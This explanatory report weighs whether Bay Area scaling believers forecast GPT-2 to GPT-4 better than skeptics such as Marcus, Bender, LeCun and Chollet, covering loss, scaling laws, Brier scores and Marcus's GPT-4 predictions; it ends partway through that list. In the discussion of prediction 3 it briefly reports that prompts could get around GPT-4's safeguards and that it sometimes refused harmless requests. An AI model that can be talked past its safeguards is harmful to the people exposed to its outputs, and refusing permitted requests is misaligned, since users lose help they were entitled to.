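# Did Bay Area Scaling Believers Out-Predict Outside Skeptics from GPT-2 to GPT-4?

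## The models, the two camps and how a forecast is scored

Between February 2019 and March 2023 OpenAI, an AI company in San Francisco, released three language models called GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4. Each took far more computing power to train than the one before. During those years some people argued for what became known as the scaling hypothesis, the claim that training much larger neural networks on more data, with little change of method, yields broad new abilities. Many of its best-known advocates worked at OpenAI or wrote for the rationalist community, a largely online movement with a base in the San Francisco Bay Area and a long-standing interest in the risks of advanced AI. Many researchers at universities and other companies doubted the claim. The models did become much more capable, and people now cite the episode as a reason to trust the advocates' later forecasts. How much trust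 is justified depends on who predicted what, when, and how precisely.

### How a language model works

A language model is a program that takes some text and gives a probability to every possible next piece, usually a word or a fragment of a word. It computes these probabilities with a neural network, a long series of multiplications and additions whose result depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Training begins with random parameters. The program predicts the next piece of a real text, compares its prediction with the actual next piece, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that piece more probable. It does this billions of times. To generate text, the model picks a likely next piece, adds it to the end, and runs again on the longer text.

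Training compute is the total arithmetic used to train a model. Researchers count it in floating point operations, or FLOP. In episode *37* (2024) of AXRP, his podcast on AI research, Daniel Filan defines one FLOP as a computer adding or multiplying two numbers.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts, so lower is better. One common unit is bits per character. The penalty for each character is −log₂ of the probability the model gave it, and the loss is the average penalty over the text. A probability of 1/2 gives a penalty of one bit, and 1/8 gives three. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern describes what a model can do at different levels of loss. Blind guessing gives a loss of 8 bits per character. Matching the frequencies of letters and spaces lowers it to about 5, and learning which words exist lowers it to 3 or 4. Near 2 bits, the model's sentences start to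 make sense. Gwern estimates that human readers score about 0.7.

Late in training, loss falls in tiny steps. In Gwern's example, always choosing the right pronoun for a woman named Janelle saves less than 0.02 bits per character, yet any reader would notice a wrong one. A small fall in loss can therefore reflect an obvious new ability, but the figure doesn't show which one. Loss falls so regularly as model size, data and compute grow that researchers fit formulas to it, called scaling laws. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) compare the situation to weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than any given day.

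Researchers test particular abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an agreed way of marking. Two come up often in forecasts. MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, where guessing earns 25%, and MATH has competition mathematics problems. A benchmark score misleads if the questions were already in the training text, so developers usually search that text for them.

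### GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening line, it could continue in the same style for a page or more and stay roughly coherent, though this took a few tries. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI estimated that about half the samples were reasonable on familiar subjects such as Brexit, and admitted that some contained oddities such as fires burning under water. GPT-2 was far behind specialized systems on translation and question answering, but OpenAI wrote that "we can expect performance to increase further with more compute and data."

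GPT-3 followed in May 2020 with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. The design had barely changed. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, describe "relatively straightforward scaling up" of the model, the data and the length of training. GPT-3 drew attention for few-shot learning, in which a user writes solved examples into the prompt, typically 10 to 100, then adds an unsolved one, and the model completes it with no further training. The usual method until then, fine-tuning, meant retraining a model on thousands of labeled examples for each task. GPT-2 had shown little few-shot ability, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021).

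Arithmetic is a clear example. With worked sums in the prompt, GPT-3 got 80.2% of three-digit additions right. According to figures Ganguli and colleagues collected, a 13-billion-parameter version got 8%, and models with under 6 billion parameters got less than 1%. GPT-3 probably hadn't memorized the answers, since Brown and colleagues searched the training text for their 2,000 test sums and found only 17. But its accuracy fell to about 10% at five digits, and it could almost never reverse the letters of a word.

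OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) does not disclose the model's size, training compute or training method, citing competition and safety. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates the compute at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. *GPT-4 Predictions*, a forum post written before the release, gives 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3, so by these figures GPT-4 used about sixty times as much. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, compared with 70.0% for GPT-3.5.

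GPT-4's most famous result was 298 out of 400 on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had scored 213. OpenAI placed this in the top 10% of test takers. That ranking looks too high. *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* estimates that GPT-4 was below the 69th percentile overall and around the 48th on the essays. The raw score was a clear pass either way. GPT-4 still invented facts, and in competitive programming it ranked below the 5th percentile.

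GPT-4 is harder to assess as evidence for the scaling hypothesis than GPT-3. OpenAI tuned GPT-4 on human feedback after the main training. This tuning probably explains little of the exam results, because the untuned version did equally well on multiple-choice exam questions. But the main training may have used better data and engineering as well as more compute, and outsiders can't separate their effects without the details OpenAI withheld.

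### Who the two camps were

"Scaling believers" here means people who publicly held or acted on the scaling hypothesis before GPT-4, wherever they lived. The core group worked at OpenAI. Dario Amodei, Ilya Sutskever and Alec Radford are named on both the GPT-2 announcement and the GPT-3 paper. Amodei and several colleagues then left to found Anthropic, a rival company, in 2021. Eight of the GPT-3 paper's 31 authors are also listed as Anthropic authors on the 2022 paper by Ganguli and colleagues.

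The believers outside the laboratories were mostly writers. Gwern Branwen set out the hypothesis at length in 2020. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former philosophy PhD student, worked by his own account at the research group AI Impacts, the Center on Long-Term Risk and then OpenAI. In August 2021 he published "What 2026 Looks Like," a year-by-year story of where AI was heading. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, did much to spread the story's reputation. In his Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander wrote "He got it all right," then immediately listed things Kokotajlo got wrong. The two men co-wrote AI 2027, a scenario about superhuman AI. Its summary, which Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum as *AI 2027*, lists "previous forecasting successes" among the grounds for its predictions.

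The skeptics publicly doubted that scaling alone would bring understanding, reasoning or reliability. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, argued that neural networks need help from explicit symbols and rules. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, argued that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn its meaning. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook (later Meta), thought text alone couldn't teach a machine enough about how the physical world behaves. François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, argued that researchers should measure how efficiently a system learns new tasks instead of its skill at known ones. These four objections differ, so evidence against one may not weaken another. Facebook and Google are also Bay Area companies, so "outside skeptics" is a loose description.

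Neither camp was uniform. Gwern had once been highly skeptical of scaling, was surprised that GPT-3 worked as well as it did, and knew of nobody who had predicted the result in numbers. Gwern also suggested a test like Chollet's puzzles as a better way to measure what GPT-3 could do. LeCun had long said that most of a machine's learning should come from unlabeled data, which is how the GPT models learn. There was a middle position too. According to Gwern, DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, believed in large amounts of compute but thought researchers still had to invent the right algorithms piece by piece.

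The best count of opinion in the wider field comes from Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, who surveyed language-technology researchers in May and June 2022, between GPT-3 and GPT-4. They put this proposition to 327 published authors: scaled-up versions of existing techniques, with any resources that could exist this century, will practically solve any important problem in the field. Only 17% agreed. The respondents had guessed that 47% of their colleagues would. Yet 57% thought recent large models were significant steps toward artificial general intelligence, and 51% thought a model trained on text alone could in some sense understand language. (On that last question 61% of respondents in the United States agreed, and 31% in Europe.)

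The 17% is the share of respondents who agreed with an extreme proposition, so it doesn't show how many experts expected a model like GPT-4. A researcher could reject the proposition and still have expected the next model to pass a bar exam, and the survey had no question about that. The sample also covered only about 5% of eligible authors and leaned toward Americans and Twitter users.

### What makes a forecast scoreable

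A forecast needs a date, an outcome that a third party could check, and a probability. OpenAI's 2019 sentence about more compute and data was correct but had none of the three. Daniel Martin Katz, a law professor in Chicago, came closer in December 2022, when he wrote that a model might well pass the multiple-choice part of the bar exam within 18 months ("quite possible," as quoted in Chicago-Kent College of Law's *Just the Beginning*). GPT-4 passed it about three months later. His forecast had a deadline and a clear outcome, but "quite possible" could mean 30% or 80%, which would be scored very differently.

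The date of a forecast also has to be certain. Gwern keeps revising the 2020 essay, which now includes an editor's note from October 2025, so anyone scoring a line from it should find an archived copy first.

Forecasting tournaments settle all this in advance. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* gives a sample question from a tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015: whether violence in the South China Sea would kill at least one person during 2013. Everyone answers the same questions with a number, which is why Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, call such contests a level playing field.

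The usual mark is the Brier score. With N forecasts, where f is each stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

A Brier score of 0 is perfect and 1 is as wrong as possible. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* shows that always answering 50% scores 0.25. A hypothetical forecaster in 2021 might have given 80%, 60% and 30% to three AI milestones, of which only the first two happened. The squared gaps between forecast and outcome would be 0.04, 0.16 and 0.09, for an average score of 0.097. Katz's "quite possible" would score 0.04 if read as 80% and 0.49 if read as 30%.

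The rule rewards honesty. If an event's true chance is p, the expected penalty for stating f is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which is smallest when f equals p. The meteorologist Glenn Brier designed it that way. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, warned that a forecaster who writes down only zeros and ones without the skill to back them "is fooling nobody but himself." (His original version adds up the error on both "rain" and "no rain," so it runs from 0 to 2. The tournament above used that version, and its scores on yes-or-no questions need halving before anyone sets them beside the ones here.)

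Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen. Brier grouped 85 rain forecasts by their stated probability and found that when forecasters had given rain a chance of 80% or more, it rained about half the time. The forecasters were overconfident, and it took dozens of forecasts to show this. One bold forecast can't show whether a person is calibrated, even if it comes true. Calibration also isn't enough to make forecasts useful. Someone who forecasts the long-run frequency of rain every day will be well calibrated, but won't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be rainy.

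A score therefore needs a baseline. In Brier's main example, it rained on 3 occasions out of 10, and repeating "30%" each time would have scored 0.42 on his scale. The actual forecasts did better, scoring 0.19, so they showed skill. For AI, the natural baseline is trend extrapolation, which extends a past curve with no further theory. This baseline is hard to beat. According to Collins's summary in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, simple rules that continue the recent past did better than political experts. *GPT-4 Predictions* uses this kind of extrapolation, starting with an estimate of compute and deriving a model size, an amount of text and finally a loss.

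Suppose such a method had given 90%, 70% and 30% to the three invented milestones. It would score 0.063. The forecaster at 0.097 easily beats the coin-flipper at 0.25 but still does worse than someone who just extends the line on a graph. A believer with that record would deserve some credit for taking the trend seriously when others didn't, but not for knowing anything beyond it.

### Accuracy, explanation and place

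The title of this report combines three questions. One is which camp was more accurate. We could answer that most clearly if both camps had assigned probabilities to the same events in advance, but they seldom did, so much of the evidence will be weaker than a comparison of Brier scores.

Why one side did better is a separate question. Believers may have had an informational edge, meaning better evidence, or a better reading of shared evidence, that makes forecasts reliably more accurate. They may also have extended a public trend, or made one large bet that happened to be right. OpenAI's staff are a harder case because they could see unpublished results and were building the models they were forecasting.

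Even if Bay Area believers did forecast better, their advantage could have come from their employers or from reading the same few websites, neither of which requires living there. Believers who lived elsewhere and skeptics who worked for companies near OpenAI are the most useful cases for judging whether location mattered.

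## The case that believers in scaling saw further

The best-known version of this case comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an investment fund. In *SITUATIONAL AWARENESS* (2024), he wrote that perhaps a few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco and the AI laboratories, understood what was coming. He said others had called them crazy a few years earlier, "but they trusted the trendlines, which allowed them to correctly predict" the recent advances. He immediately added that whether they were also right about the next few years "remains to be seen," and that they might end up as "an odd footnote in history."

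In "From GPT-4 to AGI," the first chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner explains how to trust a trendline by adding up three kinds of growth, counted in powers of ten. Between GPT-2 and GPT-4, training compute grew 3,000 to 10,000 times, and better algorithms had the effect of multiplying it by another 10 to 100. The third kind, which he calls "unhobbling," covers changes that get more out of a trained model, such as tuning it on human feedback or having it write out its reasoning. Models had improved steadily with each tenfold increase, so anyone who kept count could roughly predict how capable the next one would be, which he says is "how a few prescient individuals saw GPT-4 coming."

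Aschenbrenner names none of these individuals there and cites none of their forecasts, so the evidence has to come from older documents. His count also goes beyond the scaling hypothesis, which allows for little change of method, whereas two of the three kinds of growth he counts are improvements in method. He treats algorithmic progress as another trend because it has come at a fairly steady rate for about a decade. That's reasonable, but it makes his claim broader and easier to satisfy.

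The record shows foresight only if the believers had a reason to think scale would work, said so before the results came in, and believed it enough to risk money or careers on it, and if most other experts, looking at similar evidence, disagreed.

### Why scale should work

The historical argument comes from *The Bitter Lesson*, a two-page essay that Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, published in 2019, a month after GPT-2. Sutton finds the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. Researchers build their own knowledge of the subject into a program, which helps at first and satisfies them. Then computers get cheaper, and a simpler method that uses more computation overtakes the program. In the 1970s, for example, speech programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did far more calculation.

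Sutton also offers a reason why experts would keep repeating the mistake. Computing gets much cheaper, but over slightly longer than a typical research project lasts, so within any one project hand-built knowledge looks like the better choice. Without some such reason, the disagreement of so many experts should have counted against the believers.

But Sutton's essay is about search and learning in general and never mentions language models. It supports scaling GPT only if language models are the right thing to scale, and Sutton seems to doubt that. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had interviewed Sutton the year before, describes him as unconvinced. Patel tentatively paraphrases him as saying that a system with the real core of human learning wouldn't need billions of dollars of data and purpose-built exercises to learn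 to use a spreadsheet.

Gwern argued in 2020 that a model could learn about logic, causes and people's motives by predicting text, because people draw on this knowledge when they write and leave traces of it. Once a model has learned spelling and common word pairs, it can lower its loss only by getting harder things right: that ice cream in a freezer doesn't melt, that a character who died ten sentences ago is still dead, or which schemer in a story knows about which scheme. Each such error barely changes the loss, as with the wrong pronoun for Janelle. If a model could predict every text as well as a person can, Gwern sees no grounds for denying that it understands.

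Gwern argues that training on enough varied data ends up favoring general procedures, even though a network could memorize instead. Gwern pictures a large network as many smaller candidate solutions competing to predict the text. Those that memorize do well early on, and with little data they win. But a table of memorized sums has to grow with every new sum, while a procedure for addition stays the same size. Gwern explains few-shot learning the same way. Web text contains so many slightly different tasks that a general way of picking up a task from its context takes less capacity than learning each one separately.

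Gwern admits that the argument had never seemed convincing in advance. Plenty of algorithms can solve any problem in theory but are useless in practice. The necessary text might not exist, or any affordable model might learn only surface patterns. The theory therefore holds only if loss keeps falling at a price somebody can pay and networks lower it by learning general rules. Only a large, expensive experiment could test those two conditions.

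### What GPT-3 added

GPT-3 was that experiment. Gwern had expected the returns to scale to be shrinking by about 100 billion parameters, judging from other companies' large models. At 175 billion they weren't. The GPT-3 paper's formula for the trend, which Gwern uses, is

loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

where C is training compute in petaflop/s-days (one of these is the work of a machine doing 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day). Every tenfold increase in compute therefore cuts the loss by about 10%. GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop/s-days give a loss of 1.73, and a thousand times as much compute would give 1.24.

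Gwern writes that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss of about 3.3. This appears to mix two units, since 3.3 is in bits and the formula uses natural logarithms. In the formula's units, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so GPT-3 reduced it by closer to a quarter. The error doesn't weaken the argument and may even strengthen it, because few-shot learning had appeared after a smaller improvement in loss than Gwern thought, and the next thousandfold increase in compute was expected to bring another improvement of about the same size.

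Few-shot learning impressed Gwern more than the curve did, because OpenAI hadn't trained GPT-3 for it and the ability emerged as the model got larger. GPT-3 was also crude. Its design dated from early 2018, it could take in only a short stretch of text at a time, and its training data would have fit on a laptop. Gwern put the computing cost at about $5 million, which is tiny by the standards of government science. If a model this cheap and badly optimized could do so much, there was a lot of room to improve it.

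Gwern's expectations were mostly about size and cost. Gwern thought models with trillions of parameters were feasible for $10 million to $100 million. Judging by eye from the graphs, Gwern expected models to solve many benchmarks like WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning about pronouns, by 10 trillion parameters. Predicting text as well as humans do might take 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute. The largest training runs would reach that in 2027 if their compute kept doubling every 3.4 months, though Gwern called the extrapolation irresponsible and cited the common view that the doubling had to stop soon.

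The essay contains almost no predictions about abilities. Gwern asked what a further 30% fall in loss would bring and answered "I don't know," adding that nobody else seemed to know either. More specific predictions followed in 2022. Gwern also thought GPT-3 was unlikely to change many organizations' research philosophies, let alone start an arms race. The 2025 editor's note concedes that, roughly, a race did follow. Gwern thus understood the technology well but misjudged the industry, which matters when a forecast depends on both.

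### What believers said in advance

The essay came out after GPT-3, so it counts as a forecast only of what followed. Evidence that any believer foresaw GPT-3 would have to come from earlier statements, specific enough that GPT-3 could have proved them wrong.

Ilya Sutskever, later a co-founder of OpenAI, has the longest public record of forecasts. While he was at Google, he and his colleague Jeff Dean both said in talks that they were confident large ten-layer networks, with enough training data, could match people at any perception task that takes a tenth of a second. Gradient Flow's *Deep Learning oral traditions*, a blog post from the time, records the reasoning. A neuron fires about ten times in a tenth of a second, so the brain can't be using more than about ten steps in sequence, and ten layers should be enough. Sutskever gave MIT Technology Review a shorter version in 2015 for its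 profile *Ilya Sutskever, 29*. The forecast was good by the standards of the field because it included a mechanism and a testable outcome, though it had no date.

He also spoke more broadly. In a 2015 podcast, transcribed in Interconnects' *Ilya on deep learning in 2015*, he said of a deep network that "it's very hard to imagine what kind of things it cannot do." He recalled that in the early 2000s researchers widely believed nobody could train a network with ten hidden layers. The obstacle turned out to be the size of the random numbers that training started from. If they were too small, the signal faded to nothing as it passed through the layers, and training could not improve the network. Believers came to see this as a model of how researchers tend to overcome obstacles in AI, with a small technical fix and no new theory of intelligence.

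All of this concerned supervised learning, in which people label each training example with the right answer, whereas the GPT models learn from unlabeled text. In an interview with David Beyer while he was still at Google, Sutskever said that training a very large network on a lot of data would "almost necessarily succeed," but he also called learning without labels "mysterious" and said it had no important application yet. His early record supports his judgment about vision and speech, but it also shows he hadn't yet foreseen GPT.

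By 2018 OpenAI's leaders were making larger claims in public. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, gave a conference talk that September called *OpenAI and the path toward safe AGI* (2018). Its abstract credits the company's results in robotics, video games and language to "simple ideas coupled with large amounts of computation," and notes that the compute in the largest training runs had been doubling every three and a half months. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly an AI that can do most things a person can.) Two months later, according to the AI news site Synced (2018), Sutskever said in a keynote that OpenAI had reviewed six years of progress and concluded that "near term AGI should be taken as a serious possibility." Both talks came before GPT-2, so the believers didn't invent their view afterwards. But "serious possibility" has the same problem as Katz's "quite possible,"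 and neither man said what the next language model would be able to do.

The most direct ancestor of the scaling hypothesis is "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", a memo that outsiders know from Dario Amodei's later interviews. Amodei told Patel in 2026 that he had written it at OpenAI in 2017. As he remembers it, he argued that clever new techniques matter little and that about seven things matter a lot: the amount of compute, the amount of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, a goal that can keep driving improvement at any scale, and one or two conditions that keep the calculation numerically stable. He also recalls that GPT-1 had just come out, which would put the memo in mid-2018, a small discrepancy in an account that rests on his memory. He says the memo wasn't specifically about language models.

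Amodei gave Patel a longer account in 2023, in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*. At the Chinese company Baidu, around 2014, he added layers to a speech recognition network, trained it for longer and gave it more data, and the results improved very consistently. He assumed this was peculiar to speech until Sutskever told him, "The models, they just want to learn." Over the next few years he saw the same pattern in a video game and in robotics, and he concluded from GPT-1 that language was the place to apply it.

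His account is more modest than the versions other people tell about him. He says he was about 50% confident in 2019. When he saw GPT-3, he wondered whether adding reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) would be more worthwhile than scaling further, and he says he was "not prescient" about how much further scale would go. These admissions make his recollections more believable, since people who polish their past usually leave such things out, but his recollections still can't replace a dated document.

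### Money and careers

Believers also point to what they did. Gwern quotes Sutskever as saying that the ideas behind deep learning had long existed, and that once data and compute were available, the missing piece was conviction. According to Gwern, OpenAI had that conviction but lacked money. Unlike DeepMind, it could not draw on Google, so the nonprofit set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise funds for larger models, in effect betting the organization on the scaling hypothesis. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that he and his co-founders were among the first to recognize the scaling laws in 2019 and 2020. They then left OpenAI to start Anthropic.

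Action of this kind is evidence of sincerity if it involves more risk than an insincere person would take. By that test the believers look sincere, certainly more so than someone who only wrote posts. But sincerity doesn't show that they had good grounds, since researchers who spent decades on rival approaches staked their careers too. The believers may also have risked less than it seems. Gwern notes that OpenAI had little to regret if it lost, because it could never have beaten DeepMind at DeepMind's own approach. And when the possible payoff is enormous, a bet is worth making even if the chance of success is 50% or well below, so founding a company on the scaling hypothesis is weak evidence of how likely its founders thought the hypothesis was.

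Aschenbrenner's own bet came too late to count here, since it backs his forecasts for the years after GPT-4. His fund, Situational Awareness, was founded in September 2024, according to its website, and Fortune (2025) put it at $1.5 billion a year later. The fund gives him an interest in having people believe his forecasts, as Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* pointed out when his essays appeared.

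### Resistance from the field

Predicting GPT-3 and GPT-4 is a reason to give someone special trust only if most experts didn't expect them, and there is decent evidence that they didn't. Synced wrote in 2018 that many AI experts considered AGI a far-fetched fantasy with existing technology, although someone could think so and still expect much better language models. The behavior of other laboratories is stronger evidence. Gwern checked five months after GPT-3 and found that nobody had announced a comparable model with even a tenth as many parameters, apart from a 17-billion-parameter one that Microsoft had built before GPT-3. Companies with far more money than OpenAI evidently didn't think the result was worth copying quickly, or at least not publicly.

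Aschenbrenner's best example is the MATH benchmark. Its creators wrote in 2021 that increasing budgets and parameter counts would be "impractical for achieving strong mathematical reasoning" if trends continued. The best models then solved about 5% of the problems, and by mid-2022 one solved 50%. That was a surprise, but it doesn't fit the story of believers against outsiders well, because the creators worked mostly at Berkeley, in the Bay Area. They had also said that progress would probably need new algorithms, and Aschenbrenner acknowledges in a footnote that the model that reached 50% answered each problem 64 times and took the most common answer. Much of the improvement came from scale, but some came from this change of method.

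Amodei gave Patel a generous explanation for why so many capable people missed that scale worked. Baidu had told him to build the best speech recognizer he could and given him plenty of data and processors, which made the discovery easy. A young academic has to come up with something clever and new, and has little reason to spend a year making an old method bigger. He calls his own discovery "almost like beginner's luck." If he's right, the believers' jobs gave them part of their advantage, separate from the unpublished results that OpenAI's staff could see.

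Gwern was much harsher, accusing AI researchers of having "no coherent model of how AI progress happens" and of not learning from failed predictions. Gwern argued that their reassurances were worthless as evidence because they would have said the same things whether or not the scaling hypothesis was true. Gwern challenged them to say whether they had made a written prediction of anything like GPT-3, and which task or number would change their minds.

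The charge holds only if the skeptics' views implied something that GPT-3 contradicted and the skeptics then carried on as before. Gwern's essay can't establish this for the whole field, because it mostly describes an authoritative tone without numbers and doesn't go through dated claims by named researchers. The challenge is still a good one, and it applies to believers too. In December 2020 Gwern added that almost no researcher would say which abilities a model with one, ten or a hundred trillion parameters would have, and that nobody was on record predicting the specific abilities of GPT-2 or GPT-3.

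## The case for the skeptics and what they predicted

Gwern had challenged skeptics to name a task or number that would change their minds. The challenge did not fit the best-known skeptics well, because most of them had never claimed that larger models would stop scoring higher on tests. They argued that the tests didn't measure what mattered: whether a model understands meaning, reasons soundly, is reliable and learns efficiently. Some of their claims still implied that a larger model would fail at something specific, and in December 2022 Gary Marcus published a list of predictions for GPT-4.

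### Why skeptics thought scaling would fall short

In January 2020 Marcus published *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* in The Gradient, an online magazine about AI. John Locke held that knowledge comes from experience, while Immanuel Kant and later Noam Chomsky held that minds start with built-in structure for things like space, cause and grammar. Marcus treated GPT-2 as a test of this old question because it had almost no built-in structure and had learned from a great deal of text. He praised its fluency and its ability to stay on topic, but he found that it lost track of simple events. When he typed that he had put two trophies on a table and then added another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. When he typed "I grew up in Hamburg", it went on to claim that it spoke fluent English.

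Marcus concluded that prediction is only one part of understanding, since people often understand words they didn't expect. To follow a story, a reader must track who did what, where and why, and Marcus thought that was outside the scope of a system like GPT-2. A month later, in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), he proposed hybrid systems that would combine learning with explicit knowledge and reasoning.

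Marcus's best-known essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, appeared in the magazine Nautilus in 2022, a year before GPT-4. In it, he applied the same argument to scaling laws, writing that a falling loss needn't mean growing comprehension. He added that scaling laws are only observations and may stop holding, as Moore's law arguably did for computer chips. He wrote that the field was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns," and cited research in which scaling began to falter on toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense.

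Marcus wanted AI to make more use of symbols, meaning codes that a program manipulates by fixed rules. A program that applies the rule x = y + 2 is right for every value of y, whereas a neural network trained on examples may be accurate only near those examples. He cited a 2021 competition in NetHack, a dungeon game that generates a new map each time, in which a purely symbolic program beat the best neural networks 3 to 1. He later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling wouldn't lead to AGI. That was its main theme, but the remark about diminishing returns was a nearer-term claim that could be checked against GPT-4.

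Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, a linguist at Saarland University, made a more abstract argument in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define form as anything observable in language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between form and what a speaker intends to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. Understanding a sentence means working back from its form to the speaker's intention. A language model's training data contains only form, so they argue that the model has no way to learn meaning from it.

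They illustrate this with two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns and eventually cuts in, pretending to be one of them. It can handle small talk, but then the other person reports a bear attack and asks how to make a weapon from sticks. The octopus has never seen a bear or a stick, so it can't work out anything useful.

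How much the argument rules out depends on what counts as "only form." Bender and Koller also imagine a system trained on computer programs without seeing what the programs do, and accept that it might learn some meaning if the code came with tests stating the correct outputs. But ordinary web text contains a lot of similar material, including worked sums, questions with answers, and instructions followed by reports of what happened. So someone can fully accept their argument and still expect a model to learn a lot from real text.

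Yann LeCun objected to learning from text alone. If someone puts an object on a table and pushes the table, the object moves too. LeCun believed that no text explains this because it is too obvious to write down, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. He had no objection to neural networks or to learning by prediction. In a January 2022 interview, he called filling in missing words a great success and declined to argue about whether it was "just statistics," since intelligence might be statistics of some kind.

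LeCun thought machines would have to learn such things from video, where the method behind GPT doesn't carry over easily. A language model can give a probability to each word in a list of perhaps 100,000, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. He said AI still had less common sense than a house cat. In March 2024, he made a related point about efficiency in *Yann Lecun*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, saying that machines couldn't learn to drive in 20 hours or clear a dinner table as any 10-year-old can.

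LeCun and Marcus disagreed about GPT-2's failures. When Marcus first published the counting errors, LeCun attributed them to a quirk of numbers, which the network hadn't specifically trained on. Marcus called it "absurd" to excuse GPT-2 because it had seen only text, since people can understand a six-word story without pictures. A text model that reasoned correctly about tables would therefore have been a serious problem for LeCun's view, while Marcus would have asked how reliably it did so.

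François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) makes the most useful of these arguments for interpreting benchmark scores. Chollet separates skill, or performance at a given task, from intelligence, which he defines as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. With unlimited training data, a developer can reach almost any level of skill at a task, and the score will show little about how the system would handle something new. By this definition, a model could pass every exam in GPT-4's report and still have low intelligence if it had to train on a large part of the internet to do so.

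Unlike the others, Chollet also built a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), made up of puzzles with colored grids. Each puzzle shows a few examples of a transformation, such as filling in enclosed shapes, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules differ from puzzle to puzzle and Chollet kept some puzzles secret, which makes memorization much less useful.

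### Marcus's seven predictions for GPT-4

Marcus posted *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-4* on Christmas Day 2022, eleven weeks before the release. Coverage by the news site The Decoder, published while GPT-4 was still a rumor, confirms the date. He began with praise, writing "I guarantee that minds will be blown" and predicting that GPT-4 would "totally eclipse ChatGPT." He also said that he knew several people who had tried it and that all of them were impressed, so his praise was closer to a report than a forecast.

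Seven "dark predictions" followed, none with a probability. The best evidence of how they held up at GPT-4's release is OpenAI's own technical report, in which the company is fairly open about the model's weaknesses.

1. GPT-4 would be "a bull in a china shop" and make a significant number of stupid errors that are hard to anticipate. Marcus gave no error rate, so it's hard to imagine a language model in 2023 that would have proved him wrong. He was right. OpenAI reported simple reasoning errors that seemed out of keeping with the model's abilities elsewhere.

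2. Its reasoning about the physical, psychological and mathematical world would remain unreliable. It would solve many items from earlier benchmarks but trip over longer and more complex problems, and nobody should trust it for medical advice. "Unreliable" is vague, but the predicted pattern of results is partly scoreable, and it appeared. GPT-4 got 92% on GSM-8K, a set of grade-school word problems (OpenAI had included some of the set's practice questions in training). On the AMC 10, a high school mathematics contest, it got 30 points out of 150, which is what random guessing earns on average. It scored 75% on a medical self-assessment exam, up from 53% for GPT-3.5, which is impressive but not a safe basis for treating patients. The weakness at contest mathematics has since gone: in July 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical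 Olympiad.

3. Fluent falsehoods would still be common and easy to induce, safeguards would be too weak in some cases and too strict in others, and bad actors would eventually copy much of GPT-4 without its safeguards. "Common" and "eventually" make this hard to score. The first two parts were right in substance. GPT-4 did 19 percentage points better than GPT-3.5 on OpenAI's internal tests of factual accuracy, yet it still invented facts. Users could still get around its safeguards with specially written prompts, and it sometimes refused harmless requests. The third part wasn't true at release, but by 2024 anyone could download models of roughly GPT-4's ability.

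4. Developers wouldn't be able to connect its output reliably to other software, such as a database or a virtual assistant. This describes a practical test, though Marcus didn't say how many failures would count as unreliable. It is the most doubtful of the seven. OpenAI was already using GPT-4 to classify answers as acceptable or not and feeding those verdicts automatically into its own training process. That is a much narrower job than running an assistant, and OpenAI published no general test, so the prediction may still have been true at release. It didn't stay true for long. Developers now routinely have language models call other programs and run code.

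5. GPT-4 by itself wouldn't be an AGI. Without outside help it wouldn't beat Cicero, Meta's program for the negotiation game Diplomacy, or drive a car reliably, or make a robot as versatile as the housekeeper in *The Jetsons*. These are the most concrete outcomes on the list and also the safest bets. OpenAI's report includes no test of any of them, but nothing in it suggests that GPT-4 came close.

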